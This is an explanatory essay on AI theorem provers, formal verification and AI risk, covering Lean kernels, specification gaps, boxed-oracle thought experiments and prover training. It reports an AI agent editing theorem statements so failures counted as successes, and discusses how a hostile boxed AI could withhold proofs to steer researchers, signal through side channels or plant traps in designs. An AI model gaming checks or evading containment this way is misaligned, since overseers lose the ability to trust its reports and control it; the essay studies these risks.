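# AI theorem provers and AI risk: does automating formal verification speed up dangerous capabilities or protect against them?

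## What AI theorem provers do and why their effect on risk is disputed

An AI theorem prover is an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in a language a computer can check. Most of today's provers are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, working with a *proof assistant*, a program that rejects a proof if any step is faulty. Lean is the most popular with mathematicians. Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) are older. Proof assistants can also check proofs about software, for example that a compression program always restores the original file. Engineers call this *formal verification*.

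In 1961, the AI pioneer John McCarthy argued that checking proofs would be among the most useful things computers could do, according to *Feedback Loops Guide AI to Proof Checking* in Communications of the ACM. But for decades people had to write the formal proofs, which took them years. In 2026 machines took over much of that work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes *autoformalisation*, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a proof assistant's language, as a practical reality. Hales's examples include a project on Fermat's Last Theorem, announced by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, that produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who was leading a human effort on the same theorem, had expected it to take about 100 person-years. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for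 the working mathematician*, writes that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

Whether this makes the world safer is disputed. Proofs that take little effort to produce could rule out whole classes of security holes. But a machine that can prove hard theorems might also be good at many other things, and some researchers worry about *capability risk*, the risk that work on such machines makes AI more powerful, or powerful sooner, than people can handle safely. Both the hope and the worry start from the fact that a machine can check a formal proof perfectly without understanding it.

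### Formal proofs and the kernel

An ordinary proof is an argument that persuades other mathematicians. It skips steps that the reader can fill in, and sometimes a skipped step turns out to be false. A *formal proof* includes every step, and each line is an axiom, an assumption, or a consequence of earlier lines under a fixed rule of logic, so checking it is tedious but requires no insight.

Here is a small theorem in Lean, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

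```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if `a` and `b` are each twice some whole number, then so is `a + b`. The proof comes after `by`. The two `obtain` lines assign the names `k` and `m` to the halves of `a` and `b`. The last line gives `k + m` as half of the sum, and a routine called `omega` does the arithmetic. Replacing `k + m` with `k * m` produces an error message.

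Commands such as `obtain` and `omega` are *tactics*, small programs that spare the author from writing out every logical step. Tactics are complicated and may have bugs, but a tactic alone cannot get a theorem accepted. As the Rocq manual explains, tactics build a "proof term", a complete low-level proof, which a separate component then verifies. That component is the *kernel*, the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof. If a bug in `omega` produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

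Specialists call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes a formulation in which the proof may run to several megabytes while the program that verifies it stays small, and a sceptic can run their own checker. The idea is much older than language models but suits them very well. A model can take the place of a tactic or a human author, and nobody needs to trust the model or know how it found the proof. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes the resulting division of labour, in which the AI explores and Lean confirms.

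Users still have to trust some code, and Naskrecki writes in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* that the engineering aim is to concentrate that trust in code small enough to inspect. Kernels have had bugs, and Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have become very good at finding them. In response, the Lean team now ships four kernels besides the official one, so that a user can have the same proof rechecked by programs that different people wrote in different languages. One of the four has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision.

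### Why finding is hard and checking is easy

The proof of the theorem about even numbers needs only one idea, `k + m`, and the rest is arithmetic. Harder theorems need hundreds or thousands of such ideas, and their statements don't show what those ideas are.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Suppose a proof takes thirty steps, and ten moves look sensible at each step. There are then 10³⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try, while a checker given the right sequence has only thirty steps to verify. The search is harder still in real mathematics, because a step may consist of inventing a definition or an intermediate result, and there is no list of those to choose from. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists.

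People have taken far longer to write large formal proofs than computers take to check them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines, according to Hales. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers had verified by 2009, took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or half a working day per line of code. One of Lean's new kernels can check all of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems, and more than 700 people have contributed to it since 2017.

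"Easy" here means that checking takes no ingenuity, though it can still take a large computer. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at home, which ran out of memory. Compiling it took a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura concedes that the present method of rechecking with outside kernels does not scale to developments of that size.

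The gap between finding and checking also explains why AI developers became interested in proof assistants. Proof assistants can supply a *verifiable reward*, a training signal computed by an automatic check, such as whether the kernel accepts a proof. The model attempts a proof, the kernel accepts or rejects it, and training reinforces whatever led to accepted proofs, with no human marking the work. Essays and business plans have no comparable automatic check. In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, compares training on proofs to the game of Go, where a program can play against itself indefinitely because the rules settle who has won.

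### From theorems to software

A computer program is a precise object, so one can prove theorems about it. The useful theorems usually have the form "for every possible input, the output has such-and-such a property". A proof can establish this even when the possible inputs are unlimited, which testing cannot do because a tester can try only some of them. But someone first has to write down the property, in a statement called the *specification*.

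Take a function that sorts lists of numbers, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. An obvious specification is that the output must be in order:

```lean
def InOrder (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

theorem empty_passes : InOrder (fun _ => []) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The definition requires that, for every input list `xs`, no number in the output is larger than a number that comes after it. The theorem below it is about a function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. This function meets the specification because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. Lean correctly accepts the one-line proof, even though the "verified" function is useless.

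The repair is to add that the output must be a rearrangement of the input:

```lean
def SortsCorrectly (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

Now the empty list fails, since it is not a rearrangement of 3, 1, 2. Both conditions are needed, because a function that returns its input unchanged always returns a rearrangement but sorts nothing. "Rearrangement" is also more precise than "the output contains the same numbers as the input". A function that turns 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 satisfies a loose reading of the second wording but loses one of the 2s. In *Week 9* of a set of teaching notes, Sullivan proves that a simple method called insertion sort meets the full specification. The method puts the numbers one at a time into a list that is already in order, and the proof follows the same steps. Inserting a number in the right place keeps the list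 in order and neither loses nor duplicates anything. If both facts hold for one insertion, they hold after any number of them.

Even the repaired version leaves things out, such as a limit on running time, so a function that took a century to sort a thousand numbers would pass. In security software, the omitted requirements can be the ones that matter most. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of an encryption library that passes every test, but whose running time depends slightly on the secret key, so an eavesdropper who measures that time can learn something about the key. A proof would expose the flaw if the specification required constant running time.

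Pure mathematics has the same weak point. The Xena post shows a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition, but its kernel would reject any attempted proof of it. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. A careful user therefore keeps track of the *trusted base*, meaning everything a proof relies on: the kernel, the specification and, for software, the model of the machine that runs the program. Faults in each of these have caused failures in real projects.

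### Five claims that the dispute runs together

*Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?*, a forum post, addresses the question directly. The author hopes that better provers will make software, and perhaps even the motivations of AI systems, easier to understand, but sees no way to limit what superhuman mathematical reasoning could be used for and cannot rule out that it would extend to pursuing goals in the real world. Arguments of this kind tend to repeat without being settled because they involve at least five separate claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

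The forum author mostly fears *training spillover*, in which training a model to prove theorems improves its other abilities. This claim is empirical, and it is false for any system that gets much better at Lean but no better at planning, persuasion or ordinary programming. Some companies are counting on the same effect that worries the forum author. Marblestone notes that the start-up Harmonic raised $75 million on the prospect that mathematics would teach models to reason more reliably in other fields, but regards the extent of such transfer as an open question.

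*Research acceleration* is the claim that AI development goes faster because AI researchers use provers, or use what provers discover. It does not depend on spillover, since a machine that could only prove theorems might still find a quicker algorithm for training neural networks or certify a new chip design. De Moura advertises something close to this as a benefit. Companies now spend months testing the low-level routines that run machine learning on new hardware, and de Moura forecasts that an AI that writes such a routine and proves it correct would cut that to hours. This is an advocate's promise rather than a measurement, but anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast should probably count the speedup as a harm.

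AI theorem provers might also help attackers. Someone who tries to prove a program secure and fails has often learned where it is insecure. De Moura describes Veil, a tool built on Lean for checking the protocols that several computers use to coordinate. When a desired property does not hold, Veil produces a concrete sequence of events that breaks it. Designers can use that sequence to fix their protocol, but someone checking another organisation's protocol could use it to start developing an attack. Mathematical skill might also weaken encryption directly, since ciphers rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. It is less clear how much attackers gain from formal proofs in particular, because they need only one flaw and don't need to prove that the rest of the system is secure.

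Defenders do have a use for the certificate. Galois, a company that works on formal verification, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that if AI can automate proofs, engineers could prove flaws absent beforehand, and security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next one. De Moura's example of what this might prevent is Heartbleed, a single bug in a widely used encryption library that survived two years of code review and exposed the communications of millions of people. But this would require people to write specifications that cover what attackers actually do, and organisations to then replace the old software with the proved version. A better prover speeds up neither step very much. Attackers and defenders would draw on the same skill, so the technology is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both protection and harm, and evidence that one side gains does not show that the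 other doesn't.

The most ambitious claim is that provers can help make AI itself safe. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful means of controlling a hostile AI, because no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. They imagine DNA-synthesis machines that run only with a proof of safety, and chips that execute only certified AI programs. ARIA, a British government research agency, has built a funding programme around a related idea. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* says the growing bottleneck is less the raw power of AI than people's ability to direct it toward outcomes they can trust.

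A prover with a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false theorem, but someone must still state formally what should be proved. The requirement that a sorting function's output be in order and a rearrangement of its input fits on one line. Specifying that a new molecule is "safe for humans" is far harder because it would require a mathematical model of human biology, and a proof could be flawless while the model was wrong. So it is quite possible for provers to make web browsers and banks much more secure and contribute almost nothing to the control of advanced AI.

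### Risk compared with what

Anyone who says that work on provers "raises risk" is comparing it with what would have happened without that work, even if they don't say so.

Suppose a laboratory trains a specialised prover that reaches a certain level of skill nine months before general-purpose models would have. The project's effect is whatever follows from that lead. Attackers and defenders both get the skill earlier, and any spillover or acceleration also happens earlier. If general-purpose models would have reached that level in the same week, the project did very little harm or good.

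There are signs that the interval is often short. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 442*, describes a shift from highly specialised mathematics systems to general models with the right tools attached. Clark cites a team that used Numina-Lean-Agent, which runs on standard models, to solve every problem in the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates. In software, de Moura reports that a version of Claude with no special training in theorem proving rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte and at every compression level. However, both results used Lean, which people had spent more than a decade building, largely to make proofs easier. General models might have been slower to learn the skill if nobody had worked on proof assistants, so the baseline for a single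 new project differs from the baseline for the field as a whole.

The baseline also differs for each claim. For training spillover, the fair comparison is a model trained with the same computing power on ordinary programming problems and informal mathematics. For research acceleration, it is a laboratory whose staff already use the best general AI. An attacker without a prover still has conventional bug-finding tools and a chatbot, and a defender without one can still patch, test, or rewrite old code in a safer programming language. For making AI itself safe, the comparison is whatever else the same researchers would have tried.

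## Arguments from theory: is a machine that only proves theorems safe, and is it useful?

Researchers worried about advanced AI were debating theorem provers well before language models could write Lean. They imagined a machine that was smarter than its makers and possibly hostile, and asked whether people could safely get anything valuable from it if it only proved theorems. They had almost no evidence, so they relied on definitions and thought experiments.

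### From an oracle to a single bit

The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on Arbital, a 2010s online reference site. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the mathematics of AI safety. In the dialogue, Alice repeatedly proposes safer designs and Bob finds flaws in them. The second half is only a rough sketch, but the argument is easy to follow.

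Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions, called an *oracle*. Bob replies that it is only as safe as its builders' ability to give it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to state formally. An oracle is also less useful than a "genie", an AI that acts in the world and could stop other people from building a dangerous AI. The restriction is therefore worthwhile only if it adds enough safety to make up for the lost usefulness. People could recover the usefulness by asking the oracle to write the code for a genie, but then they might as well have built the genie.

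Alice next puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs it inside three layers of simulation, and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob objects that something much cleverer than people may find ways to affect the outside world that they haven't thought of. It might send signals through the radio waves its transistors give off, or manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice shortens the answers to a few bits and controls their timing, so that a delay can't carry a message. She would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world through the arrival of powerful AI. Bob thinks even this is dangerous, because a hostile AI could pick the policy more likely to produce another hostile AI, and the two might cooperate without communicating.

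Alice's last design takes away that choice. People pick a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), whose axioms are enough to derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The AI sends a proof to a checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then burns the checker so that nobody can read the proof. Bob agrees that "this complete system might actually work" but calls it useless.

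### How much safety one bit buys

A hostile AI asked to compare two policies can give either answer, but however clever it is, it cannot produce an accepted proof of a false theorem, provided that the axioms are consistent and the checker works. *Provably safe systems* depends on the same fact.

Even an AI that outputs only true theorems can withhold a proof it has found. If people ask about 20 theorems and the AI can prove them all, it can produce any of 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of answers by staying silent on some. This does no harm if nobody acts on the pattern, but if people choose each question based on earlier answers, the AI has some influence over where their research goes. A commenter on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* page briefly says that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. Bob therefore probably concedes a little too much, although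 nobody has shown that a few missing proofs could steer anyone into a disaster, and withholding proofs seems to give the AI far less influence than free text would.

A more practical worry is that the checker may have bugs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that current plans to rebuild the world's important software with proofs all assume that the proof tools are reliable. Alice's box depends on this even more, because its checker has to withstand input from an adversary smarter than the checker's programmers. A flaw in the logic would let a false theorem through. An ordinary programming error could be worse if it let a malformed proof take control of the computer running the checker.

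In any case, Bob's concession doesn't cover how people actually use provers. Mathematicians download AI-written proofs, compile them on their own machines and read them. The models that write the proofs also write ordinary code and hold conversations.

### Useless for what?

Alice suggests asking the box whether the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem about prime numbers, has a proof in ZF. She says the box might take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob asks how that would save the world. Speaking for MIRI, he says its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and most of their work is coming up with theorems. He adds that if they had always had the box, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month.

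Bob's standard is very high. *AGI Ruin*, an essay that Yudkowsky published in 2022, defines the challenge as obtaining, by any strategy, a significant chance that anyone survives. On this view, only *pivotal* achievements count, meaning those large enough to stop every other group from building an AI that kills everyone. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes Yudkowsky's example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though the post objects to the idea that AI developers should actually plan to do this. Improving public debate would not count, because it would not stop a rival laboratory. Secure banks and hospitals are also useless by this standard. A reader who thinks that risk comes in degrees and that smaller improvements add up has no reason to accept Bob's verdict just because the box would not be pivotal.

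Bob's other premise, that people seldom know which theorem they want, may well hold for MIRI but does not hold for formal verification, where an engineer with a program and a specification wants to prove that the program meets the specification. If the answer is 1, the engineer has what they wanted and needn't read the proof. Even in more conceptual research, easy access to proofs might help more than Bob allows, because someone who has just invented a definition could quickly check whether it has absurd consequences. But this would take many small questions, and each would give a hostile AI another chance to stay silent.

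A single bit is of little use to many mathematicians. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that an AI-written paper explains the routine set-up at length but introduces its crucial idea deep in the text, without emphasis. The result has a Lean proof, but that gives Yuen no understanding of it. Alice's box would be even less helpful because it would destroy the paper.

Alice then proposes letting the machine suggest theorems, so that it could show MIRI the form of, say, a *tiling agent*, an AI that can build successors with the same goals as its own. This makes Bob "very worried". The machine would provide the outline of an AI design along with a proof about it, and the outline could contain some trick of decision theory that later lets the machine take over. The proof would not protect against this, because an adversary would have written the specification.

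Yudkowsky argues that people overestimate how much safety restrictions on an AI bring, and that an AI restricted enough to be safe often has no obvious use. He therefore advises anyone who proposes such an AI to describe in detail how they would use it. This is good advice even for people who reject the pivotal standard.

### Getting more than one bit out of the box

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a forum post published within a year of *AGI Ruin*, takes up the challenge. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can, and "unaligned" means its goals are not the ones its makers intended.) The author wants to extract whole designs from a hostile machine without letting it choose anything about them. The post credits Paul Christiano with a similar idea, in which the box would use homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data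 without decrypting it.

"It only proves theorems" is a weaker restriction than it sounds, because Alice's checker also works for any yes-or-no question where a "yes" comes with a *certificate*, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. It includes whether a cipher has a key that unlocks a given message, and whether a program has an input that crashes it. The commenter on Arbital observes that the theorem box is equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a complicated logical formula true.

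But the checker cannot confirm a "no". Church and Turing's result rules out an ideal oracle that could. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains that such a machine could tell whether any program ever halts. A 0 from a real prover means only that no valid proof arrived. There may be no proof, or the AI may have failed to find one, or it may have refused.

This ambiguity lets a hostile AI choose which design people find. Suppose three codes, 011, 101 and 110, would each solve some problem, and people try to find one by asking about its digits in turn. They first ask whether any solution begins with 0. The true answer is yes, but the AI stays silent, so the checker prints 0 and the people conclude that solutions must begin with 1. The AI has steered them away from 011 and can choose between the other two in the same way. With real designs, it might steer people to one that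 contains a trap.

To close this gap, the post uses *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover and picks some of the questions at random. For example, two networks each have six points and six links, which form a hexagon in the first network and two separate triangles in the second. Every point has exactly two links, so counting links doesn't tell the networks apart. The prover claims that they are different, meaning that no renaming of the points would turn one into the other.

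The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, renames its points at random, and sends the prover the resulting list of links. The prover must say which network the list came from. If the networks differ, a capable prover is right every time. If they are the same network with different names, the prover can't tell which one was picked and is right only half the time. When the test is repeated 20 times, the chance of guessing correctly every time is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can therefore be nearly certain that no renaming turns one network into the other, without trying any of the 720 possible renamings. A hexagon and two triangles are easy to tell apart by eye, but the same test works on networks with millions of points, and the verifier never has to compare them.

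Around 1990, theorists proved that a verifier with modest computing power and secret random numbers can use this kind of questioning to confirm the answer to any problem that a computer could solve in a reasonable amount of memory, no matter how long it took. This class of problems, called PSPACE, includes perfect play in many board games, generalised to boards of any size. In the general method, the verifier turns the prover's claim into an equation between polynomials and tests it at random numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim nearly always fails the test.

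The people looking for a code can now insist on proof of a "no" as well as a "yes". They ask whether a solution begins with 0 (yes), then with 00 (no), then with 010 (no), and arrive at 011. The AI could not have led them to 101, because it would have had to prove the false statement that no solution begins with 0. It takes a few questions to find the length of the shortest solution, then about *n* more to find a solution of *n* digits. A reader of the post objected that a single bit would show only that a design for, say, a molecular machine exists, and that finding it might still be extremely hard. The author replied that this was true of the simple checker but that the digit-by-digit method recovers the whole design, which is mathematically correct.

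The scheme has worse problems, several of which the author acknowledges. Nobody knows how much extra computation the AI would need to act as the prover. The AI could also still refuse to answer some questions, so that people asked different ones and ended up following a plan that suited it. The author calls this "a potentially fatal obstacle" and offers two partial remedies. People could replace or modify an AI they suspected of holding back, but to suspect it they would have to know how hard the questions were. Or they could commit beforehand to what they would ask after each possible answer, but planning this might be no easier than solving the original problem. The timing of answers is easier to control, because the box can hold every answer until a fixed deadline.

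Even if the AI cooperated perfectly, the method would not protect against a bad specification. It rules out malice by the prover by leaving the AI no choice, since it returns only the shortest solution, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. If asked for the shortest program whose output is always in order, the AI may well return one that outputs an empty list. The author concedes a similar problem with using the oracle to design more understandable AI systems. Such a design would not be a deliberate trap, but it could be unsafe for the same reasons as any other system chosen because it scored well on a formula.

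The post's list of uses is also less reassuring than the author seems to intend, because the uses that look feasible are mostly dual-use or speed up AI. The author considers it fairly clear that the oracle could find proofs, design software and hardware to a specification, discover security flaws and break ciphers, and probable that it could improve AI itself. The author thinks none of these would be pivotal, and public knowledge of them would probably draw more investment into AI. The two uses that might be pivotal are molecular machines and AI that people can understand. The author isn't sure that the oracle could deliver either, since someone would first have to describe the goal mathematically, which nobody has done.

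### Ray's more modest case

In a forum note from about 2022, Alex Ray asks whether automated theorem proving is a good thing for a safety-minded researcher to work on. Ray thinks a pure prover is more likely to be beneficial than an AI that does science and engineering in general, less likely to be catastrophic, and correspondingly less useful. The main benefit would be security. Better provers could verify software and cryptographic algorithms, and might help bring about a world where "defense wins", with strong security and privacy everywhere by default. Ray accepts that this would backfire in some scenarios, such as when narrow AI systems are used to watch for the development of AGI, presumably because secure computers would also hide dangerous projects, but still expects a benefit on balance.

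The comparison with a science AI is partly plausible, because a machine that knows nothing about cells or people is poorly equipped to design a virus or run a fraud. But a pure prover could still help people attack software and ciphers, so the claim that it is "less likely to be catastrophic" is stronger for physical dangers than for digital ones. Ray also places the benefits in the digital world.

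Another forum member replied that better verification isn't enough for defence to win, because somebody also has to work out what the specifications should say. That isn't a purely mathematical question, and better provers won't help much with the hard parts. Ray agreed, adding that this had seemed too obvious to mention. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues on similar grounds that benchmarks that grade AI on informal proofs measure the wrong thing.

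The reply weakens Ray's case but doesn't refute it. Some security requirements are short and clear, for example that only someone with the right key can open a file, or that a program never reads memory outside its own. Proofs of such properties would be useful even if nobody wrote a specification for "this system is secure". But Ray also admitted to knowing of no other way good theorem proving would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. If that is right, the case that theorem provers reduce this risk depends almost entirely on security, and on how many of the important flaws can be ruled out by specifications people can write.

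Ray also considered whether work on provers might lead to a breakthrough in general AI, but thought this unlikely. In Ray's view, the theorem-proving systems of the time were less like a system that could "read and understand all mathematics papers ever written" than like a much stronger AlphaGo, the program that became superhuman at Go, beating a world champion in 2016, but could do nothing else.

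Others expected the opposite. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote that "good" theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI", in a passage that MIRI published with the transcript of a September 2021 discussion. If so, no prover can be both excellent and narrow, and Ray's comparison with a science AI fails. One argument in the discussion under *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* gives a possible reason. The language models of the time responded quickly but had little memory in which to develop a thought, and mathematical statements are an extremely precise format for storing thoughts and building on them. According to this argument, a model that learned to do this well would think like a mathematician, and it is hard to say which subjects would be beyond it.

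This is suggestive but not conclusive. Mathematicians reason well about other subjects, but they also learned about the world the way other people do. A program that had seen only formal proofs might stay as narrow as AlphaGo. Soares and Ray disagree about how machines acquire mathematical ability and what else they acquire along with it, and no one can deduce the answer from the definition of a proof. Theory also can't establish how large any of these effects would be, or whether a real AI would ever withhold a proof to get its way.

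Ray acknowledged that the optimism depends on how provers work. If they moved from game-like search towards reading the mathematical literature, Ray would no longer see them as a specially beneficial kind of AI and would judge work on them like AI research in general. This conclusion is milder than Soares's, since it implies that such provers are no worse than other AI. People can check whether it applies by looking at what the strongest provers learned from and what else they can do.

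## How provers have been built: specialised systems and general models

Alex Ray's optimism about theorem provers depended on how people would build them. A prover that treats mathematics as a game, the way AlphaGo treated Go, might stay narrow, while one that learns from everything mathematicians have written probably won't. Since 2020 researchers have built provers of both kinds and many that combine the two, and the strongest provers of 2026 are general-purpose models. It is much harder to establish whether the specialised systems helped these models become the strongest.

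### Learning from the kernel's verdict

Most specialised provers learn by trial and error from the kernel's verifiable reward. The model writes many attempted proofs of a theorem, and a training step makes the accepted ones more likely in future. The slightly better model then tries again, and once it can prove most of one batch of theorems it moves on to harder ones. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, describes the usual reward as a binary signal of success:

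```
R(x, y) = 1   if the kernel accepts y as a complete proof of theorem x
R(x, y) = 0   otherwise
```

A check must confirm both that the proof is complete and that it proves the original theorem. Lean lets an author write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and a model that can edit the file may also change the theorem into an easier one. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three AI agents on verified programming. One, running the freely downloadable model Kimi K2.5, often altered text it was not allowed to change, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes until the researchers added a check that restored the original text, and a training loop without such a check would reward such edits.

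If the model makes N attempts y₁, …, y_N at a theorem, the simplest training rule changes the model's parameters θ in this direction:

```
(1/N) · Σ R(x, yᵢ) · ∇θ log π(yᵢ | x)
```

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes attempt yᵢ given x, and the gradient ∇θ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which a small parameter change raises that probability fastest. Multiplying by R removes every failed attempt from the sum. If all N attempts fail, the sum is zero and the model learns nothing from the theorem, even if some attempts were nearly correct.

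Builders raise the difficulty of practice theorems gradually because a model learns nothing from a theorem until one of its attempts succeeds. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model has a 40% chance of getting each step right. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. With 64 attempts per round, the chance of at least one success is about 0.7%, so the first success takes about 150 rounds on average. With a five-step theorem of the same kind, the model succeeds in nearly half of all rounds. If practice on five-step theorems raises its chance per step to 60%, it can then prove the ten-step theorem in about a third of rounds. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover from 2025, generates its own practice problems of increasing difficulty for this reason.

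### Searching, writing and repairing

The calculation also shows why it helps to work on a proof in pieces. If each step could be checked immediately, the model would need about 2.5 tries per step, or 25 in all, instead of 9,500 complete attempts.

*Tree search* is meant to capture some of this saving. The model proposes a single tactic, Lean applies it and reports what is left to prove, and the model proposes another. Trying several tactics at each point produces a branching tree of partial proofs, so the program can return to an earlier branch when one fails. Lean can confirm only that a step is legal, and many legal steps don't lead to a proof, so the search also needs some estimate of which partial proofs look promising. Unlike a move in a board game, one tactic can replace a goal with several new ones, all of which need proofs. HyperTree Proof Search, a 2022 system from Meta, adapted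 search methods from game-playing programs to that structure.

A model can instead write the whole proof in one go, which is quicker, but one wrong line can invalidate it. Slides from a talk at ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, describe an attempt to combine the two methods. The builders turn the record of a search into one long chain of written reasoning and train a model to produce such reasoning. They describe this as bringing "O1-style reasoning" into formal mathematics, borrowing from OpenAI's o1, a general model released in 2024 that reasoned at length before answering.

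An *agent* works more like a programmer. It writes a proof, compiles it, reads the error messages, edits the file and compiles again. Galois' 2025 account, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, suggests that Lean suits this way of working because it is so strict. People find the strictness miserable, but it gives an agent a detailed error message for every mistake.

### Where the practice problems come from

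A training loop needs more theorems than people have formalised, so builders use autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, a fine-tuned version of the company's general model Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean, according to Chen and Jiang. It produced multiple versions of each problem, for a total of about 80 million formal statements.

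Many translations are wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit of miniF2F, a popular set of competition problems in Lean, which found systematic differences between the formal statements and the originals. Such errors are a serious fault in a test but matter less in training, because a prover can usually still practise on a mistranslated problem. The kernel checks a proof just as reliably when the theorem is not the one intended, so training can still work as long as some translations are neither trivial nor impossible.

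*AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ABEL that roughly matched the best results of its time using only 244 formal statements for reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear that a prover needs 80 million.

### The specialised line, from GPT-f to Aristotle

OpenAI's GPT-f, from 2020, was a language model that searched a tree of proof steps in Metamath, an older proof language. Later work moved the method to Lean and added the loop of attempting proofs, checking them and retraining the model. So even the first system in this line took its main component, a language model, from general AI and specialised it for theorem proving.

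AlphaProof is the best example of the AlphaGo approach. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, modelled it on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned by playing against itself. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and outputs tactics and an estimate of how promising a proof state is. It learned first from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then from 300,000 examples of a proof state paired with a good tactic, and then by trial and error on the 80 million translated statements. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants and trains on those before returning to the original. In the example above, this would mean learning to prove five-step theorems before returning to the ten-step one.

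Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. This was the first time an AI had reached the standard of a silver medal, and it put a specialised prover clearly ahead of the general models of the time. But AlphaProof relied on a general model to translate its training problems into formal language. It could not have generated its own curriculum by playing against itself, the way AlphaZero did.

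Later open provers relied more on general models. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, learned from examples written by the company's general model how to split a theorem into smaller goals. Goedel-Prover-V2 learned to use Lean's error messages to correct its own proofs. Yao says these later provers use stronger base models and sometimes replace explicit search with reasoning inside the model.

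Aristotle, built by the start-up Harmonic, is a hybrid system. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it combines a fine-tuned model that searches for proofs with a separate process that reasons informally, and it reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems. Other systems had also reached that standard by then.

### Olympiad gold without Lean

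*Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, a position paper from December 2024, called formal reasoning indispensable to the next stage of AI in mathematics. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary English. Google DeepMind, which had built the formal prover AlphaProof, reached gold the same month with a version of Gemini that also worked in ordinary language. At least for contest problems, then, a model could reason well enough without a proof assistant.

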